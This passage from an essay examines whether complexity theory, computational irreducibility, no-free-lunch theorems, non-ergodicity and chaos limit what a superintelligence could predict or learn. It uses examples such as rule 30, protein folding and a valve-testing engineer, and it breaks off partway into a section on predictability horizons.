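Naam's examples of stubborn problems included protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 had only three possible positions, the chain could take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Theorists proved in the 1990s that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models.

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, nevertheless predicted many protein structures in 2020 about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It learned from known structures how sequence relates to shape, and it used the tendency of amino acids that touch in the folded protein to mutate together across related species. According to *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, the team has released over 200 million predicted structures. Natural proteins were probably never typical of the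 hard cases, because a chain that took exponentially long to find its working shape would be useless to a cell, and evolution would tend to eliminate it.

The success is narrower than the phrase "solving protein folding" suggests. A predicted structure doesn't show how the chain folds into it. Many proteins have no single shape, or change shape as they work, and predicting their full range of motion is still difficult. Predictions also tend to be less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Solving the underlying quantum equations exactly is still as impractical as Naam said, but predicting structures doesn't require it.

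### Problems that resist approximation

For cities on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest. If the lengths of the links can be any numbers, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour at most a million times as long as the shortest. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether a road network has a tour that uses only existing roads, which is an NP-complete problem. Every existing road would be assigned a length of 1 and every missing road an enormous length. A single missing road would then push the total far beyond the guarantee, so the algorithm would have to return a tour without one whenever such a tour exists.

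That proof needs wildly unequal costs. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, extends this kind of hardness to problems without such extreme values. If an ordinary proof has one false line in a million, a reader who samples a few lines will probably miss it. The theorem provides a way to rewrite proofs of "yes" answers to NP problems, with only a polynomial increase in length, so that spot checks work. A reader who inspects a fixed number of bits at random places always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any purported proof of a false claim at least half the time.

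Each possible spot check translates into a few clauses of a logical formula. If the original answer is "yes", some assignment satisfies every clause, but if it is "no", every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of them. An algorithm that could estimate the largest satisfiable fraction closely enough would therefore solve the original problem. When each clause has three variables, setting the variables by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight combinations of values makes a clause fail. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy 88% of such clauses, even when some assignment satisfies them all.

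Hard cases can also arise by chance. Formulas made of random three-variable clauses almost always have many solutions when there are few clauses per variable, and almost always have none when there are many. The change comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest near that ratio. A formula there with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that handles industrial formulas with millions, because random clauses lack the structure that makes it useful for solvers to record contradictions. Other heuristics can solve random formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, just below the change, but they cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

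### Ciphers and adversaries

Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every instance they generate. NP-completeness doesn't ensure this, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy almost everywhere else, so P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that any cipher is secure. The widely used RSA cipher depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two secret primes. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but researchers who factored a 250-digit product in 2020 needed about 2,700 years of processor time, and common RSA keys have 617 digits. A large quantum computer could factor such keys, so designers have begun to use problems with no known fast quantum method.

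Adams is probably right that greater intelligence would not be enough to break every well-designed cipher. *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory sets practical bounds on AI, but a comment beneath it also predicts that some ciphers would withstand a superintelligence. The comment adds that this may not matter in practice, and the history of espionage supports it. A hard problem constrains an intelligence only if there is no way round it, and Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency has got round encryption: it intercepted computers in the mail to implant bugs, tapped private cables between data centres, stole keys and put back doors in software.

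Attackers can use hard problems too. A heuristic that usually works is valuable for predicting an asteroid's orbit, because nobody chose the orbit to make the heuristic fail. It offers little protection against an attacker who knows the heuristic and can search for inputs on which it fails. For example, someone who knows how a server's version of quicksort divides its lists can send a million items in the worst order and force it to make 500 billion comparisons. The defender can prevent this by dividing the lists at random, because the attacker can't arrange the items to exploit choices the server hasn't made yet.

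Randomness doesn't help when nearly every instance the attacker can generate is hard. In 2012 the security company Kaspersky found Gauss, a spying program with an encrypted section. The program derived the key from the names of files and folders on the computer where it ran, so the section would unlock only on its intended target. Kaspersky could not decrypt it and publicly asked cryptographers for help. Creating the puzzle took Gauss's designers far less effort than solving it would take a defender.

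### Mathematics as a test

Dean and Naibo argue from three premises that mathematics is inherently difficult. The first is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding which statements have proofs accurately measures how difficult that goal is. The second is that this complexity is high, because the problem is undecidable for the usual axioms of mathematics and coNP-complete even for simple propositional logic. The third is that problems this complex are inherently difficult for any computer people can build. Dean and Naibo conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions.

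In 2024, Dean and Naibo knew of no prominent open question that a computer could take credit for resolving, and they wrote that such a case would be "highly germane". They attributed the smaller successes to refined brute force. In 2016, for example, Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver to show that the whole numbers up to 7,824, but not those up to 7,825, can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. Dean and Naibo observed that such results establish only that some finite, checkable object exists, whereas many famous conjectures have a more complicated logical form.

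Cases of the kind that Dean and Naibo called germane may have appeared since. Genewein and colleagues list a proof by OpenAI that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. Many of these have formal versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The AI proofs that VP and VNP differ, if correct, also do more than exhibit a finite object, because they rule out every polynomial bound.

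A list of successes omits the questions the same systems failed to answer, so it doesn't show how often they succeed. Undecidability doesn't determine their success rate either, because it concerns the infinite class of mathematical statements, and people attempt only finitely many.

AI may even change what theorists believe about hardness. Genewein and colleagues also mention that systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that SAT with three-variable clauses needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. If one of these refutations proved correct, SAT would have faster algorithms than most theorists expect, though P and NP could still differ.

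No amount of success could overturn the theorem that every machine fails to decide some mathematical statements. The new results, if they hold up, count against Dean and Naibo's premise that this classification accurately measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. Dean and Naibo had taken seriously the possibility that naturally occurring questions are easier or harder than arbitrary ones. A worst-case bound doesn't identify which questions a given system will fail to answer.

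## Are there processes that can only be predicted by running them?

Heuristics work when a problem has structure they can exploit. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since 1985, at most length in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that many natural processes lack such structure. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what one of them will do after a million steps takes about as much computation as the process itself does.

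### Rules 90 and 30

Wolfram's best-known evidence comes from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new colour for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells' colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

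Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour becomes black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and a cell with a black left neighbour becomes black only if both of those are white. From a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

```
step      rule 90          rule 30
 0           1                1
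 1          101              111
 2         10001            11001
 3        1010101          1101111
 4       100000001        110010001
 5      10100000101      11011110111
```

Rule 90 produces Pascal's triangle, with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. Row t represents the binomial coefficients C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things from t, with white cells between them. Row 4, for example, comes from 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only its ends are black. By Lucas's theorem, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a binary 1 in every place where k has one. Comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits is therefore enough to find the color of a cell in row one million. The cell 128 places in from the left edge has k = 64, and it is black because a million in binary has a 1 in the 64s place. Running the automaton that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

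The shortcut also works from other starting rows, because the pattern from several black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns from each cell alone. If the starting row is disordered, rule 90 produces rows that look random but are still easy to compute far ahead, so looking random is weak evidence of irreducibility.

The centre column of rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and nobody has found a way to compute its cells without running the automaton. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the column (*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*): whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0 and 1 occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell requires an effort at least proportional to n. Even if the last answer is yes, there could still be a large shortcut, because the direct method needs on the order of n² cell updates.

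Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if a Rule 30 pattern starts from a finite number of black cells, none of its columns ever settles permanently on one colour. It is still unknown whether the centre column could end up alternating between two colours.

Other parts of rule 30 do have shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) studies the diagonals parallel to the right edge, each of which repeats. The eighth diagonal repeats every 32 steps, and three binomial coefficients modulo 2 give the colour of any cell on it. This doesn't provide a shortcut for the centre column, which crosses onto a new diagonal at every step. The periods grow without limit on deeper diagonals, and nobody knows how to find the formula for each new diagonal with little enough computation to make a shortcut.

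### What theorists have proved

Theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but no one has proved that rule 30 is one of them. The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses the theorem to show that no method can speed up every program on a universal machine (one that can run any program) by more than a factor of about log² n. But the problems used to prove the theorem are artificial, much like the program that defeats a halting predictor by doing the opposite of what it predicts.

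Of the 256 rules, rule 110 provides the strongest case for irreducibility. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, so a suitable starting row can make it carry out any computation. His construction was exponentially slower than the computer it simulated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an efficient one and used it to prove that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. This means that every problem in P can be translated, with very little computation, into the problem of finding a given cell's colour after t steps from a given starting row. Most theorists think that dividing a P-complete problem among many processors cannot speed it up enormously, though they haven't proved this. If they are right, a superintelligence could divide the cells of each row among a billion copies of itself, but the copies would still have to compute most rows in order.

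Neary and Woods's construction also rules out a general shortcut for rule 110 as powerful as the one for rule 90. For rule 90, Lucas's theorem gives an answer in time that grows with the number of digits in t, not with t itself. A method that did the same for every starting row of rule 110 could solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time, which is provably impossible. Smaller savings remain possible, and so do large ones from particular starting rows.

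Because rule 110 is universal, some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Even when a process's long-run behaviour is unknown, there may be shortcuts for predicting many of its steps. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a system based on the Gemini language model to study 11 small Turing machines. The system found rules that cover many steps of each machine at once and proved them in the Lean proof language. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

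Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence goes well beyond these theorems. It states that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. Wolfram infers that a predictor can't systematically work out what such processes will do faster than they do it, and he expects them to be common in nature. The principle is a conjecture, and Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, finds it open to objection both as a claim about automata and as a claim about nature. Even if it is true, Wolfram's inference needs another premise, because two machines that can compute the same things may do so at very different speeds. A universal system may also spend most of its time on easy computations, as a laptop does when it displays a clock.

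### Defining "no shortcut"

Irreducibility is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye found that the obvious definition is too strict, because it requires every predictor to pass through all the states of the process. For example, a program could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap the final cell back. This saves no work, but rule 30 would fail the definition because the program never writes down the true colours of the earlier cells.

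Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow a predictor to take a slightly different path. Let T(n) be the time the fastest program needs to list the first n values of a sequence in order, such as the colours in the centre column. Another program, which computes only the nth value, counts as an approximation of this listing if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to the answer, it writes down pieces of data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order.
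- One fixed procedure can turn each rᵢ into the ith value of the sequence, in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per value.

The sequence is irreducible if every program that computes its nth value for every n is an approximation in this sense. The program with swapped colours is an approximation because swapping the colours again recovers each value.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute the nth value of an irreducible sequence more than a constant factor faster than listing all the values up to it. Any program that computes the nth value can be modified to convert each rᵢ into the ith value as soon as it appears. The conversions add negligible time in total. The modified program lists every value up to the nth, so it must take at least about T(n), and the original must take nearly as long.

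The definition works better for single cells than for whole rows. Swapping the colours of an entire row takes about as long as computing the row, so the program with swapped colours would no longer count as an approximation, and rule 30 would count as reducible for a trivial reason.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any explicit example is irreducible. Their candidates included rules 30 and 110, the powers of 2 in decimal notation and the sequence of primes. The last two are poor candidates because their terms can be computed without most of the earlier ones. Repeated squaring goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and with fast multiplication it reaches a large power much sooner than a program that lists every power. Known algorithms can also find the nth prime without listing the earlier primes, in a time that grows roughly as n^(2/3). A sequence can therefore seem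 irreducible until someone finds a shortcut.

### Predicting the large scale

Physicists rarely need to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata that seem irreducible can be predicted in less detail. They grouped every N neighbouring cells into a block and every N steps into one long step. They then looked for a way to label the blocks, using fewer labels than there are possible colour patterns in a block, so that the present labels of a block and its two neighbours always determined that block's next label. When they found one, the labels formed a new automaton that followed the original exactly, but in less detail.

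The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, but the new automaton can be as complicated as the old one, so success doesn't necessarily make a rule predictable. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the search would have succeeded with more computing power.

The cellular automaton rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but a coarser description of them is easy to predict. If its cells are grouped in threes, and each block is labelled black when all three cells are black and white otherwise, the labels follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start.

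This forecast is exact but gives little information. For a block of three to be all black after 12 steps of rule 146, 27 neighbouring cells must all have been black at the start. In a random starting row, the chance of that is about one in 134 million. The forecast is therefore almost always "not all black", without specifying which of the other seven patterns the block will have. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplest coarse description records only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first step, a prediction they called trivial.

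In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Such descriptions can be very useful. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without any information about individual molecules. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from this example that irreducibility only reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. That conclusion is too strong, because the relevant variables depend on the question. The engineer at the chemical plant can use the gas law to calculate the pressure in a tank, but she can't predict from the pressure alone when a microscopic crack will make a seal fail.

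Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to define irreducibility and finds that each rules out only some perfect form of prediction: one method for all cases, an answer for arbitrarily distant times, or complete precision. Practical prediction comes in degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 is better than one of 16, and both may be useful. He concludes that a process can be irreducible and still predictable in the ordinary sense.

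He is right that irreducibility alone doesn't make useful forecasts impossible, but it doesn't follow that a useful approximation exists. He also overstates the coarse-graining results when he writes as though irreducibility always disappears at lower resolution. No known shortcut predicts the colour of a single cell in rule 30's centre column better than a coin toss, but the proportion of black cells among the first million is much easier to forecast, since it is very close to one half. Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, the only way to learn whether a good approximation exists, and how much computation it needs, may be to find it and run it.

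### Wolfram on AI and science

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems are partly predictable. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that a predictor can work out with limited effort. He thinks science has succeeded by concentrating on these pockets, and that AI may help find more. But he answers the question in his title with a firm no, because some questions will always fall outside the known pockets, and he sees no alternative to simulation for those, "with AI or otherwise".

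He illustrated this with a neural network of 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers. It trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide, and had to continue a pattern from its first part. The network did well where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it was often roughly right but got the details wrong, and small errors led to larger ones.

Wolfram tested a small network that had to guess how a pattern would continue without running the rule that generates it, so his result is weak evidence about more capable systems. As he acknowledges, an AI that can run the rule will predict everything correctly. For a pattern of 64 cells by 64 steps, that takes about 4,000 updates, which is trivial for any computer.

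### When a simulation can outrun the world

Irreducibility limits how many steps a predictor can skip, but not how fast it can take them. When Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten state the principle in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), they make an exception for faster computers, which can still finish before the process they simulate. A superintelligence could therefore forecast an irreducible process if its simulation ran faster than the process and started from good enough data. Whether it can do so depends on how much detail the forecast needs.

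Predicting planetary orbits takes little computation. A program can treat the Sun and the eight planets as nine points, with gravity acting between each of the 36 pairs. If it advances them one day at a time and each step takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, a processor that performs a billion operations per second covers about 2,700 years of motion every second. That is more than 80 billion times faster than the planets themselves move. The program computes every step, but it is fast because it represents the enormous number of atoms in each body as one point. Small errors in the starting data, which grow over millions of years, are the main limit on such forecasts.

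A glass of water is far harder to simulate if every molecule matters. It contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and simulations of molecular motion advance by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time. At a modest 100 operations per molecule per step, simulating one second of the water's motion takes 8 × 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need almost two million times the age of the universe. A computer a trillion times faster would still need about 25,000 years.

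Energy is an obstacle too. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a computer that simulated the water in real time would use about 13,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less, but the computer would still have to store and update the state of every molecule. Since a computer needs many atoms to represent each molecule, one about the size of the glass is very unlikely to run faster than the water if no shortcut exists at this level of detail. The real molecules' paths would also diverge from the simulated ones almost at once. *Prediction* (2010) estimates that a gas molecule's path becomes unpredictable after only a few collisions.

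Engineers almost never need to track individual molecules to predict how water flows. They describe the water by its velocity and pressure at each point of a grid, which is enough to calculate the flow through a pipe, often in less time than the flow itself takes.

Nobody knows how detailed a simulation of a brain must be to predict what a person will do. Simulating a brain at the molecular level would be several times harder than simulating the glass of water. At the level of nerve cells, a brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. If each carries one signal per second and a signal takes ten operations to simulate, the total is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a thousandth of what the largest supercomputers can do. Counting only arithmetic operations, such a simulation could run far ahead of the person. But neuroscientists haven't established whether signals between cells determine what someone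 will do next week, or whether chemical changes inside the cells matter too. A simulation would also need measurements of that particular brain and a forecast of everything the person will see and hear, which might include the prediction itself.

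## Do the no-free-lunch theorems limit a superintelligent learner?

Planning, simulation and inference need a model of the world, and a forecaster usually has to learn that model from data. The best-known limits on learning are the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. People often cite them as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist, which would seem to rule out a superintelligence that learns well in nearly every domain.

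### The theorems and a toy case

A learner sees the correct labels of some cases and must predict the labels of cases it hasn't seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates his result that all learners perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. This distribution is the main assumption, and it gives every possible way of labelling the cases the same weight, whether or not the labels follow a pattern. Performance is measured only on the unseen cases.

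Suppose the engineer at the chemical plant has tested all but three settings of the valves. Each of the three either leaks (x) or is safe (o), so there are eight possible worlds. Here is how many settings she gets right in each world with two different guesses:

```
world              ooo  oox  oxo  oxx  xoo  xox  xxo  xxx
she guesses ooo     3    2    2    1    2    1    1    0
she guesses xox     1    2    0    1    2    3    1    2
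```

Both rows add up to 12, an average of 1.5 out of three. Any other guess gives the same average, because each setting leaks in exactly four of the eight worlds, so either prediction about it is right in four. Her earlier tests can't help, since all eight worlds are consistent with them.

Feedback between predictions doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, learning each day's result before making the next prediction. Each of the 128 possible prediction rules is right on all three days in exactly one of the eight possible histories and wrong on all three in exactly one other.

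The no-free-lunch theorem for search covers algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by testing one new point at a time. If every possible function has the same weight, all such algorithms perform equally well on average. An engineer who looks for the highest pressure by moving towards higher readings would then find it no sooner, on average, than one who moves towards lower readings.

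### Worlds without patterns

Nearly all of these equally weighted worlds have no pattern to learn. A plant with seven valves has 128 settings, and a list of which settings leak is a string of 128 zeros and ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, so a string with a strong pattern has low complexity. At most one such list in 1,024 can be printed by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the list, because there are too few short programs.

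Averaging over such worlds means assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Under the same assumption, human astronomers would predict eclipses no better than a coin toss. Because they predict eclipses reliably, our world isn't typical of the average, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to stop near the human level.

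Wolpert averages over all possible problems to show that nobody can prove one method better than another without assuming something about which problems are likely. Cross-validation, for instance, tests several methods on held-back data and picks the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. Wolpert doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world, but he argues that knowing they aren't is not enough to justify cross-validation, because the actual distribution might favour either method. If every possible distribution over problems gets the same weight, the two methods tie again.

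Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average needs a justification as much as the first did, and that Wolpert hasn't supplied one. They defend the weaker claim that for any rule that takes in only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favor some explanations of its data over others.

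Most practical learning algorithms take their bias as a separate input, a set of candidate explanations. The engineer might consider only rules in which a single valve decides whether gas leaks. Learning theory provides guarantees that, with enough data, a good algorithm will find a rule close to the best in that set. But if leaks depend on three valves together, even the best rule in the set may be poor. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, there is no "absolute" justification for any such set.

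### Favouring simple worlds

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform weights with a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff. Roughly, it weights each world by the chance that a universal computer would produce it when running a program generated by coin tosses. A world whose shortest program has 20 bits gets about a thousand times as much weight as one that needs 30. They prove that under this prior, some learner beats chance once there are enough cases. It gains its advantage by predicting "yes" for the unseen cases whenever every case it has seen was a "yes". The proof doesn't show that the advantage is large, and they call the result "extremely weak".

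Wolpert replies that such work simply assumes a different prior. That is true, but that prior is easier to defend because it suits any world that an unknown program generates and doesn't rule out learning in advance.

A prior that favours simple functions helps less with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove that some search algorithms do better than others under such a prior, but that the expected number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because some functions are zero everywhere except at one point. They are simple to describe, but a test that misses that point gives no clue to where it is.

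Suppose a plant has 40 valves, each either open or closed, and exactly one combination of valve positions causes a leak, with every combination equally likely to be the one. A program needs only about 40 bits to specify that combination, plus a fixed number for the rest of the description. An engineer without a diagram would still need about 550 billion tests on average to find it, which would take more than 17,000 years at one test per second. Everitt and colleagues caution that the constant in their general theorem may be minute, so the theorem doesn't exclude large practical differences between algorithms. An engineer with a diagram can also avoid the problem by reasoning about the pipes instead of testing blindly.

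This plant also shows why a low error rate can be poor evidence of safety. A learner that always predicts "safe" is wrong about only one setting in a trillion, but the engineer needs to know about that setting.

### The bias of neural networks

Neural networks seem to favour simple patterns too, although nobody designed them to follow Solomonoff's prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers yes-or-no functions of seven inputs, which are like the possible leak patterns of a seven-valve plant. Averaged over all these functions, a network's error on unseen inputs is one half, as the theorem requires. The network beats chance on the simpler functions, so it must do worse than chance on others, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions and people will never need to learn most of them.

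Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested how widely a single learning bias is useful. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. The networks predicted well even though the positions of the pixels were meaningless.

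They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences more often than complicated ones, so part of the preference comes from the network's design rather than its training data.

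A general learner can also choose between biases automatically. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could compare 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and pick the best. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in arguments against automating science.

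These results are good evidence that many real problems share a structure that one learner can exploit. But people collected the datasets behind them because they expected to find a pattern, so the results don't show how common such structure is elsewhere. The calculation about 100 million models also holds only if future cases come from the same source as the held-back examples.

### The Ingenia theorem

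van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many pairs of situations and human responses as she likes. She wants a program, no longer than some limit, that responds as a human might noticeably more often than random guessing would. The Ingenia theorem states that no practical method can find one.

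The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The problem supplies pairs of a string and a yes-or-no label, with a guarantee that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Anyone with a fast learning method could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run the method, and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the earlier result.

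*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) contends that this argument is flawed because it requires a learner that works for any distribution of pairs that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia needs one that works only for human behaviour, which is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012, or even to separate dark images from bright ones.

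Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but a working learner does make some assumptions. Still, some human behaviour can't be learned from examples. Guerzhoy acknowledges that no learner can predict the ciphertext that a spy writes with a secret pad of random digits, though he considers this an unnatural test. He also says that he hasn't proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. To revive the theorem, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its structure makes it hard to learn.

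### Non-ergodic systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) base their argument on real-world systems rather than arbitrary distributions. They claim that computers can only run models, and that nobody can obtain adequate models of complex systems such as brains and societies. More computing power wouldn't help, in their view, because such systems are non-ergodic and never produce a stable distribution to learn from.

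A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average of that quantity over time in a single history equals its average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which each flip of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% are ahead, and a few very lucky players hold most of the money.

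Machine learning normally relies on future data coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition fails in a non-ergodic world, so low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later. They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Their own example shows a gap in this argument. The players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin has the same odds in every round. A learner that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate those odds and predict both that the average wealth will grow and that the typical player will be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. But if non-ergodicity is compatible with a stable distribution, they need separate evidence that a given system lacks one.

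A learner may still succeed without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain is entirely physical and responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so on their account at least one physical system succeeds without a guarantee. They reply that nobody could copy a brain, because nobody could measure the state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles, but a machine might cope with new situations without being a copy of a brain. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. This is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs that AI systems have recently produced, if those proofs are correct.

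Landgrebe and Smith are right on the narrower point that a model's past accuracy may not predict its future accuracy when conditions change. Its training results may show no sign of this.

### Cases unlike any in the data

Goldblum and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their evidence concerns whether a learner's bias suits a problem, not whether the learner will fail on cases unlike its training cases. An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how bad such a failure can be, even for a learner that rightly prefers simple rules. Adapted to the plant, the example has four valves, and gas leaks whenever valve 1 is open. The engineer has tested the eight settings with valve 1 closed and found no leaks. The simplest rule that fits her results is that the plant never leaks, which is wrong for all eight remaining settings. If she had chosen which settings to test by tossing a coin, she would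 very probably have found the true rule.

We can't draw a random sample of catastrophes for a training set. No historical record includes a disaster that killed everyone who could have kept it, so the record is equally consistent with such disasters never happening and with their not having happened yet. Wolpert points out more generally that two universes may have produced the same data so far and still differ in what comes next. A more intelligent learner can't use those data to tell which universe it is in. It has to rely on its inductive bias, which it has been able to check mainly against common events. AI weather models have this problem with extremes beyond any in their training data.

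This matters less when the unprecedented event has familiar parts. Nobody has watched a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, but the laws that determine the energy of the impact also apply to thrown stones and are well tested. We have no law as well tested for how a hundred countries would behave after a year without electricity. A superintelligence would have to extrapolate from shorter, more local blackouts, and the simplest rule that fits those could fail as badly as the rule that the plant never leaks.

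## How much further ahead can more intelligence see in a chaotic system?

Measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even with a correct model and ample computing power, much more accurate measurements extend the forecast only a little. Weather forecasts may be limited to about two weeks, however accurate the measurements.

### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast errors grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after time t the distance between them is on average about

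δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

as long as it remains small compared with the range over which the system moves. In a chaotic system λ is greater than zero. A system with many variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction in which an error can point, and the largest soon dominates.

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance Δ, which depends on what the forecast is for. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

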